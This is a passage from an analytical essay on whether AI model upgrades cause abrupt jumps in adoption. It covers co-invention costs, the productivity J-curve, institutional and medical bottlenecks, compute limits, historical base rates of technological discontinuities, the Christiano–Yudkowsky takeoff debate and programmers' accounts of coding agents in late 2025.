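Bresnahan and Greenstein tested several explanations for slow adoption using surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. They rejected the popular ones, including dependence on suppliers, obstruction by computer departments, and misjudgement of the technology's value. The evidence favoured the cost of co-invention, which was highest for complex or unusual applications and which software tools on the market couldn't easily lower. Equipment had historically made up a fifth to a quarter of a computer centre's budget, so halving its price would have saved at most an eighth of the total.

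Better coding agents may reduce the cost of co-invention more than those tools did, because they can work on software that only one company has. Finding out which new process suits the business is harder to speed up, since it takes trials with real staff and customers. Bresnahan told Stanford News that he expected people to take even longer to work out the best uses of computers than they did with electricity, because office work is more varied than factory work.

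### The productivity J-curve

Co-invention is an investment, although accounts seldom show it as one. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this distorts productivity figures. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as

g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(N) × g(N)

where g(Y), g(K) and g(N) are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and s(K) and s(N) are the shares of output that go to capital and labour. Productivity growth, g(A), is whatever growth in output the other two don't explain. The calculation goes wrong when a firm produces something that nobody counts.

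Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90 with the same workforce, so productivity seems to fall by 10 percent, even though those 10 employees are creating a valuable new process. The next year they return to their old jobs and the firm produces 115 units. Productivity seems to rise by 28 percent because the calculation doesn't count the new process as an input. The dip and later rise give the curve its J shape.

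After adjusting for such hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. They found that AI's effect was still small but growing. If an upgrade led many firms to reorganise at once, measured productivity could stay flat or even fall for a while. Weak productivity figures in the following months would therefore not prove that firms had ignored the upgrade.

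The model also assumes that investment becomes more expensive when a firm rushes it. Suppose the insurer wants to reorganise eight departments, and reorganising n departments in one quarter costs n². Doing all eight at once costs 64, four in each of two quarters costs 32, and two in each of four quarters costs 16. But each department that waits loses the savings it could have made. This table gives the total cost, including those lost savings.

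| Saving per department per quarter | All at once | Over two quarters | Over four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 | 64 | 56 | 88 |
| 10 | 64 | 72 | 136 |

The insurer would choose the slowest of these three schedules if each department saved 1 per quarter, and the fastest if each saved 10. A better model can therefore speed up reorganisation without making it easier, because the insurer loses more savings with each quarter of delay.

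### Systems designed for people

Some of the necessary investment is outside the firm's control. In *Grounded Scaling* (2026), Ding and Wang point out that companies designed websites and business software for people, who tolerate outdated stock records and shuffled search results. Their example is an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery. If the agent makes no mistakes but the systems it uses give a correct result 90 percent of the time at each step, it completes all six steps successfully on only 53 percent of first attempts.

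If the agent also gets each step right only 95 percent of the time, the success rate is 39 percent. Improving the agent to 99 percent raises the success rate to 50 percent, while improving the systems to 98 percent instead raises it to 65 percent. These calculations leave out retries and assume that errors are independent. A more capable agent could notice a suspicious price and check it elsewhere, but it can't correct another company's stock records. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs large trading platforms and would benefit if others accepted their case for more reliable ones.

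### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow adoption is that of Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting a small effect. They separate four stages:

- Invention: researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models.
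- Innovation: companies turn those methods into products.
- Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: adoption spreads through society, which may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms.

An upgrade can speed up the first two stages without much effect on the others. One reason is that organisations are cautious where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 kinds of prediction that organisations use to make decisions about people, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In less dangerous fields, they think the limit is how fast people and organisations can change. They note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

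Slow adoption can also delay the next improvement, as Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after three hours of training because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop because each stage needed trials on real roads. If improving AI for office work also depends on experience in real offices, developers must wait for firms to use one version before they can learn how to improve the next.

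In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to a new capability from its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically. The low early use supports the view that AI spreads slowly, but the later rise shows that use can change quickly when the supplier makes the decision. Even so, the switch may have changed little about what people used ChatGPT for.

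A supplier can't speed up adoption on its own when many organisations have to change together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-20th century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. Even with a better AI model, the organisations involved would still have to agree on who should pay for a new system and when everyone should switch.

AI may spread faster than electricity or the early internet did because it arrives over devices and networks people already have. Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors, and early internet users had to buy expensive computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new AI capabilities reach users instantly, whereas in the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while prices fell and connections improved. They think this difference has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. That may be right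 for the insurer's claims process, but they seem to underestimate the effect on uses that depend on one person's choice, given how quickly people tried ChatGPT.

Newman suggests two further replies. One, like Krueger's, is that AI may adapt itself to a job. The other is that early adopters, such as start-ups or countries with few rules, may take business from more cautious competitors. This shift could be fast by historical standards and still take years. If firms built around AI started with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 32 percent after five years.

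According to Narayanan and Kapoor, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is central to the objections to their thesis from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. They answer that the main obstacles to deployment lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that's true, it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

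Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. They don't mention decades or any other timescale in the four theses that sum up their view. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit them. They want to find the bottlenecks and reform the institutions behind them. If such reforms succeed, institutions could slow adoption less even without a better model.

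### Checking and liability in medicine

Medicine has several of these bottlenecks. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether testing could become faster, for example with more computer simulation. A better model might improve the simulations, but regulators would still have to decide when to accept them in place of tests on patients.

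Hospitals have good reason to distrust a developer's own tests. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, those prescriptions helped identify patients with sepsis, but an early warning tool has to work before doctors start treatment. A more powerful model trained on the same records could have made the same mistake, and might have relied on the prescriptions even more.

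Hospitals therefore need evidence from new patients. Suppose 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, and a hospital wants to be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 5 percent of cases. As in the insurer's test, the tool must catch 59 cases in a row, which means following about 2,950 patients. At 300 patients a month, this takes almost ten months.

A better tool is more likely to pass the test, but the test takes just as long. A tool that misses 3 percent of cases has a 17 percent chance of catching all 59, compared with 74 percent for one that misses 0.5 percent. Ten hospitals of the same size could complete the test in one month if they shared their results, so sharing would save more time than a better model.

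The law adds further requirements. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the United States, and the EU AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk AI. Doctors must also follow professional codes and can face malpractice claims. A more accurate model makes wrong diagnoses rarer, but a doctor who acts on one may still have to justify trusting the AI, and "the model is usually right" may not be much of a defence.

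Liability could eventually encourage adoption. If a tool clearly catches more disease and most hospitals use it, a doctor who ignores it may have to justify that decision. Courts and professional bodies would probably take years to reach that point, but hospitals that had been waiting might then adopt the tool at about the same time.

Meanwhile, doctors can use AI for less risky work. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. AI can also become common in a profession without replacing its members. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet Prospect reports that the clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when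 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

### Chips, power and restricted access

Even if every firm were ready, a sudden rise in use would need enough computing power. In the example of firms with existing infrastructure, an upgrade raised AI's share of suitable tasks from 3 to 24 percent. If each task takes as much computing power as before, suppliers need eight times as much for this work.

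Suppliers could find some of this computing without buying more chips. Suppose a supplier keeps its chips busy 80 percent of the time instead of 50, which gives 1.6 times as much computing. If it also moves chips from training new models to serving customers, so that the number serving customers grows by half, it has 2.4 times the original amount for customers. The next table shows how many more chips an eightfold rise in tasks would still require, depending on how much computing the new model uses per task.

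| Computing per task | Total computing needed | Chips still needed, compared with those now available for customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| Stays the same | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Triples | 24 times | 10 times |

The last row matters because agents may work on a task for much longer than a chatbot does. If the available chips can draw 1 gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the supplier would need about 1.7 gigawatts in the first case and 10 in the last. A supplier is unlikely to build data centres for an extra 9 gigawatts within a few months. An efficient upgrade could therefore allow a sudden jump in deployment even if a more capable model that needs much more computing power could not.

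A jump in demand is easier to supply when it is limited to one kind of work. If office work accounts for a tenth of a supplier's computing, an eightfold rise in office work makes the total 1.7 times as large. If the work accounts for half, which was programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, the same rise makes the total 4.5 times as large.

When computing is scarce, suppliers can raise prices or limit each customer's use. Higher prices would probably make casual users cut back first and may have little effect on valuable tasks. In the earlier delegation example, a fourfold rise in running costs raises the reliability the insurer needs from 0.86 to only 0.89. A strict usage limit would affect the insurer more, because it would block work the insurer was willing to pay for.

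Governments can also cut off access to a model. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Such an order could abruptly end a surge in use that followed an upgrade. It also gives firms a reason to keep a second model ready and to avoid building processes that only one model can run. This obstacle may grow as models improve, because governments have the most reason to restrict the most capable ones.

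### Which uses could still jump

When several obstacles hold back the same use, removing one may have no visible effect until the others are gone. The last obstacle removed may then seem to have caused the whole change. Manufacturers gained most from electric motors after power became cheap and they had reason to build new plants. Large organisations installed many more servers after networks could connect them. A surge in AI use could likewise follow a change in the law or new permissions, even if the model had been available for a year.

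An upgrade is most likely to cause a jump by itself where few other obstacles remain.

| Use | Main obstacles after the upgrade | Could it jump within months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new feature in a chatbot people already use | Computing power | Yes, if the supplier turns it on for everyone |
| Programming with an agent that can already reach the code | Computing power, time to check the results | Yes |
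| Sending simple complaint replies without review | Evidence of reliability, a manager's permission | In some firms, though probably not all at once |
| Settling insurance claims | New connections, a new process, liability | Only in firms that have already prepared |
| Diagnosing patients without a doctor | Tests on patients, regulation, malpractice law | Very unlikely |
| Running air traffic control | Agreement among many organisations, safety rules | Very unlikely |

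The third and fourth rows cover a lot of office work, and firms differ greatly in how prepared they are. Some could change within months of an upgrade while others take years, so total use might accelerate without a sudden jump. Adoption should come first in tasks whose results are easy to verify, partly because people need less effort to check the AI's work. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

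The amount of work people give AI can jump more easily than the amount they let it do unchecked. A programmer or an office worker can give AI much more work tomorrow and still check the results, while a hospital that wants to remove the doctor's check needs new evidence and legal approval. A jump across most sectors would require many organisations to be ready at the same time and enough spare computing power to serve them.

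## How often technologies have changed abruptly

Forecasters often start with the base rate when estimating how likely an event is. This is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tried to find a base rate for sudden leaps in technology by searching for past examples, in the hope of learning whether AI might make such a leap. AI Impacts last revised the results substantially in 2020.

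### Measuring a jump in years

The investigation covers 38 trends (37 by another of the group's counts), including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the rating of the best chess program. To compare jumps in such different things, the group converts each into years of earlier progress:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old record

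Suppose a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump put the record 95 years ahead of the old trend.

Superconductors improved abruptly in the late 1980s. These materials conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and the highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. It then rose from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to over 90 in 1987 (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). AI Impacts puts the jump at 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

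The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on the shape of the earlier trend. By Grace's rounded figures, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If explosives had been doubling in power every 500 years, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress. If they had been gaining a fixed amount each year, it equals 3 million. Nuclear weapons are far off the trend either way, but other cases depend more on which trend is used. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that fits the earlier acceleration better.

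The speed of the earlier trend matters just as much. Suppose AI's share of some kind of work rises from 20 to 60 percent in six months, an increase of about 1.8 in the log-odds. The log-odds for electric motors in factories rose by 0.14 a year, so on that trend this would be a jump of about 12 years. For hybrid corn in Iowa they rose by about 1 a year, so it would be a jump of little more than one year. If AI use is already growing quickly, a change too fast for regulators and employers to react to might not count as a ten-year jump.

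AI Impacts (2019) also doesn't count a sudden return to trend as a jump, even if a technology stands still for a century and then catches up in a day. That is reasonable for a study of inventions, but Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" would be a sudden catch-up of this kind.

### The ten largest clear breaks

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

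| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
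| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
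| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust and equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The other 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too unclear to make that remarkable.

The transatlantic flight is the most instructive case for adoption. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already reach 30 miles an hour, about the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross. Speed and range improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When range reached about 1,600 miles, aeroplanes could make the crossing, and the record jumped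 by all the speed they had gained since 1903. The use of AI can jump in the same way when gradual improvement crosses an adoption threshold. Missiles broke the record in a similar way, and Grace thinks that someone who followed the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted it.

Many jumps were also followed by faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year after 1987, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the faster growth after an exceptional upgrade may matter more than the immediate jump.

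Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. These figures are too high for technology in general because the researchers searched for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and looked online for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. But some trends cover only short periods, so the researchers may also have missed jumps.

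### Record performance and actual use

Most of these measures track the best performance anyone had achieved, which can have little to do with how many people used the technology. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money for years before selling it to a company that used it to lay cables. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but its small shells and poor accuracy made it mainly useful for frightening Parisians. The first telegraph cable failed after six weeks.

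A system can set a record without ever being used. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the fastest system that could carry a 140-character message, whether or not anyone sent one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* includes systems that could have carried a person but never did.

Where there is evidence on how much a technology was used, use often changed more smoothly than performance. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, may have put output per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. But American cotton production grew about as fast before the machine as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

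AI Impacts also grouped its trends by what they measure.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| A product's performance at its main job, such as cotton ginned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
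| Everything else, such as book production and deaths from syphilis | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Jumps were most common in single features, which one determined engineer or government can push to an extreme, and rare in measures of how well a product did its job. The groups are small, but the difference between 4.6 and 0.3 jumps per trend is large. In the last row, all five jumps come from one trend, almost certainly book production, for which the researchers had figures only every 50 or 100 years. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Growth changed a lot, but the figures are too widely spaced to locate a sudden jump.

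None of the 38 trends measures the share of people or firms using a technology, so the investigation is evidence about jumps in capability and only indirect evidence about jumps in adoption.

### When use itself changed quickly

Penicillin is the closest thing to abrupt adoption in the investigation. By June 1942 the United States had produced enough to treat ten patients, and by the spring of 1944 it had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy. Researchers had found a better way to grow the mould, and the government's War Production Board organised mass production for the troops.

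Penicillin also raised the share of syphilis patients who completed treatment, according to sources that AI Impacts collected. The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, worked in more than 90 percent of the patients who finished it. But it took about a year and could be poisonous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could complete it once doctors could treat them without a hospital stay. Its early success rate was about 85 percent. So of 100 patients who started treatment, the old drugs would have cured about 23 and penicillin about 85, even though penicillin was no more effective in those who finished. The comparison is rough, since the two success rates may not measure the same thing and later results with penicillin were worse. The launch of ChatGPT was similar in that easier access contributed more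 to adoption than a better model did.

Penicillin rapidly changed what doctors could prescribe for syphilis, but it didn't produce an equally abrupt fall in American deaths or cases. The largest departure from the trend in deaths was a drop worth five years of progress around 1940, before the drug was available in the United States. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, and the biggest change in a single year, in 1944, was worth only four years of progress. A national campaign of testing and treatment had begun in 1938 and may explain some of the early decline. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and suspects that it may have misunderstood part of the story.

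The second transatlantic cable came into use even faster, with people sending telegrams less than a day after the ship brought it into port. Telegraphs already ran on land, so the cable connected systems people knew how to use, much as a new model can fit into existing software. Grace gives no count of the messages, so the fast start is weak evidence of how much people used the cable.

Remote work in 2020 is a clearer case of a jump in use. Governments closed offices to slow the spread of COVID-19, and within weeks millions of office workers across many sectors began working from home. They already had laptops, home internet and video-calling software, so their employers could have made the same change a year earlier. Many continued to work from home for part of the week after offices reopened. No upgrade caused the change; the pandemic made nearly every employer decide at the same time,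 so they could not wait, as they usually could, to see how others managed.

These cases support the claim that use can change within weeks when the equipment is already in place. They are weaker evidence that a better version of a product can cause such a change, because the causes here were a war, a pandemic and the addition of a missing link between networks. They also can't provide a base rate, because they were chosen for being abrupt.

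### Fifty technologies from an encyclopedia

One forecaster avoided that problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, then reading about each and judging whether its progress had been discontinuous. Twelve seemed to have had big discontinuities: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors, and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Nine had medium ones, eleven had small ones, and 18 probably had none.

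Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, appeared to have had a big discontinuity. The forecaster guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm a third of the twelve, which leaves 8 percent. Among technologies that did have a big discontinuity, the average wait was 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. These figures round to about a 10 percent chance that a technology is the kind that jumps and, if it is, about a 1 percent chance of a jump each year.

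The classifications are open to dispute. The forecaster counted printing as a big discontinuity, while AI Impacts found the earlier data on book prices too ambiguous. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but the forecaster counted it because progress was so fast. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them. That is close to the forecaster's guess of a third, but eight cases are too few to confirm it. One of the researchers pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it is likely to include a jump even if jumps are rare.

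A more basic objection is that anyone with enough archives and hindsight can find a measure on which a revolution looks smooth. The number of COVID-19 cases followed a continuous curve, but governments still had only weeks to react. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether a change happened too fast for the people who had to respond to it. That question suits adoption well, but the answer depends on who is responding, because a change that surprises an insurer may already be familiar to an AI company.

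### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Much of the debate about sudden change in AI concerns what people will already be using when a very powerful system arrives. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects gradual change, though very fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

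Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a product is usually easier to build, so if many companies are competing, one of them will release the worse version first. Customers will then already have most of the benefit when the better version appears, and it will add only the difference. He and Yudkowsky debate this argument at length. For example, if an insurer's current model already settles 20 percent of claims and the next settles 25 percent, the upgrade adds only 5 percentage points, even if the total is impressive.

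Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change, replies that a system with 95 percent of the technology need not have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. Perhaps an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one, but it was useless as a source of power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, contained little that was new, but in Yudkowsky's view it broke the trend in performance. Unlike the original AlphaFold, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to begin replacing laboratory methods. Christiano responded in a later discussion that Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky).

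The disagreement is largely about how usefulness depends on quality. A tourist can still use a translation with a few errors, so a slightly worse translator has many users, but an agent that makes the same proportion of errors when paying claims may have none. Christiano's argument therefore fits uses where the quality people need varies widely, and Yudkowsky's fits those where many users need the same high standard.

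Christiano's argument also depends on people adopting the worse version before the better one arrives. If they don't, use can jump even when products improve smoothly, as in Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom".

But Yudkowsky's own examples give reason to doubt that capability alone would cause a sudden jump in deployment. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. He expects AI to have little effect on the wider economy until it is powerful enough to get around such obstacles, and then to have an enormous one. That would be an extreme discontinuity, but it gives little reason to expect one from an ordinary upgrade.

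The two also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with brains only about three times as large. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technological skill, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. The AI Impacts data somewhat support his answer, since jumps were much rarer in performance at a product's main job than in its individual features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise to very powerful AI.

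### How lumpy AI is

The economist Robin Hanson had argued earlier that progress is gradual because innovation is rarely "lumpy". Most of its value comes from many small improvements, and few single advances put one team far ahead of the others. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, to one large earthquake, which shouldn't much change an estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. Two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

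Hanson also proposes using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. In most research fields, citations are distributed across papers in nearly the same way once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. If machine learning were lumpier, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. The test is indirect, as he partly concedes, because citations may reflect how a paper ranks within its field more than how much it achieved. A reader of the blog raised a different objection, that many small improvements each added nothing to the power of a nuclear bomb until the last one made it work.

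Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* discusses how tasks might be divided among AI systems. The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, such as translating, planning or testing software, often from different suppliers. Critics answer that a single general system would be more efficient, because many tasks require the same understanding of the world and don't divide neatly. Hanson compares this view to the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Some work is cheaper to keep inside one firm, especially if it needs close coordination, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

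If AI came as hundreds of separate services, each would improve on its own schedule, and a jump in one would barely affect the total. Today's general models improve in larger jumps, since a single release can make them better at translation, programming and letter writing. But firms still adopt them task by task, with separate permissions and checks, so adoption can be much more gradual than the improvements in the models. Hanson's main concern is whether one system could leave all others behind, and he expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect the change to be spread across many suppliers than to expect it to be slow.

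### From the record to a probability

To set a prior, the starting probability before considering evidence about AI itself, a forecaster must first choose a reference class of past cases to compare AI with. The AI Impacts trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, and 1.4 percent of their new data points were such jumps. Among trends with at least one such jump, the share was 4.9 percent. The table converts these rates into probabilities, assuming that AI developers produce four major upgrades a year and that each counts as one new data point.

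| Reference class | Chance of a jump within one year | Within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts trends, counted by year | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| AI Impacts trends, counted by data point | 5% | 25% |
| Only the trends that had a large, robust jump, counted by data point | 18% | 63% |
| The 50 technologies from Wikipedia | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The first two rows use the same history but differ by a factor of about 50. Many of the old trends have years or decades between data points, while AI developers release several upgrades a year. Counting by year doesn't account for this faster pace. The estimate from counting by data point is probably too high, because it gives an upgrade that follows three months of work the same weight as a record that followed decades of it. The third row is appropriate only for someone who already believes that AI is the kind of technology that changes abruptly, which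 is much of what the forecaster wants to find out.

All four rows concern performance, and a forecast about adoption needs further corrections. The estimate should be lower because AI Impacts selected its cases for jumps, which inflates its rates, and because use seems to change more smoothly than performance records do. The change must also reach most sectors and come from one upgrade, which lowers the estimate further. But a regime change doesn't need to be worth a century of progress, and AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, compared with 14 that were both large and robust.

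Earlier AI upgrades would be a closer reference class, but there are few good observations of them. None of the three releases in Fradkin's OpenRouter data clearly produced a jump in total use. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no jumps in three releases, the estimated chance of a jump at the next one is 20 percent. The estimate is this high because three releases are too few to show that jumps are rare.

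New evidence can change the estimate, but the result still depends on the starting point. Suppose a forecaster sees evidence that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as it is otherwise. A prior of 5 percent rises to about 14 percent, while a prior of 0.1 percent rises only to 0.3 percent.

The chance of a jump across most of the economy in a given year seems higher than the counts by calendar year imply but lower than 5 percent, mainly because so many separate organisations would have to change together. The scope of the question matters at least as much. If each of 20 kinds of work had an independent 2 percent chance of a jump in a given year, the chance of a jump in at least one of them would be 33 percent. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect AI use to jump somewhere within a few years and still think a jump nearly everywhere is unlikely.

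## Coding agents after the model releases of November 2025

Programming is the best-documented case in which AI use may have jumped after an upgrade. Coding agents could already reach the files they needed, and programmers could give them more work without asking a manager. Many programmers did so in late 2025, and several credit the new models.

Commentators don't agree on which models were involved. In January 2026, Willison (2026) named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and placed both in November, as did the software writer Martin Fowler in May (Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*). But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. Willison's *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* instead names GPT-5.1, which came out on 12 November according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025). The other dates in this table come from TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025),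 and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the same date for that model.

| Model | Developer | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 12 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 |

GPT-5.2 therefore can't explain anything that people noticed in November, and four other models came out within 12 days of each other.

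### What programmers reported

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said that agents "just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand and left the other 20 percent to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. A move from 20 to 80 percent would have taken almost three years at the pace of hybrid corn adoption in Iowa. In February Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison).

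Karpathy mainly changed how heavily he used coding agents. He still advised programmers to watch agents closely on any code that matters, because the agents build on wrong assumptions without checking them and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

Others gave similar accounts. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Willison collected many more. The writer Paul Ford found that Claude Code suddenly got much better in November and could work for a full hour on a website or an app. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, judged Opus 4.5 and its successors ten times better than models from a few months earlier. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had tried AI occasionally for two years and thought it was garbage each time. In January he used it to build a lighting application for three users in a few days.

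Former sceptics are better witnesses than people who sell the product, such as Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, who reported that it had written every line of his 259 code submissions in 30 days. But sceptics can mistake gradual progress for a jump if they test agents only occasionally. Someone who tried one in May and again in January would see eight months of improvement at once. Willison was also collecting posts about an inflection, and programmers who noticed no change had little reason to write one.

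Some programmers described a smaller change. In a December 2025 discussion, *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, one reported that Opus 4.5 couldn't design a way to restore a user's session after a lost connection. When the programmer supplied a design, the agent wrote it correctly into its plan but then left out the crucial step. Another thought that agents had improved enormously, but that the improvement had taken the ten months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

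### Counting projects that use agents

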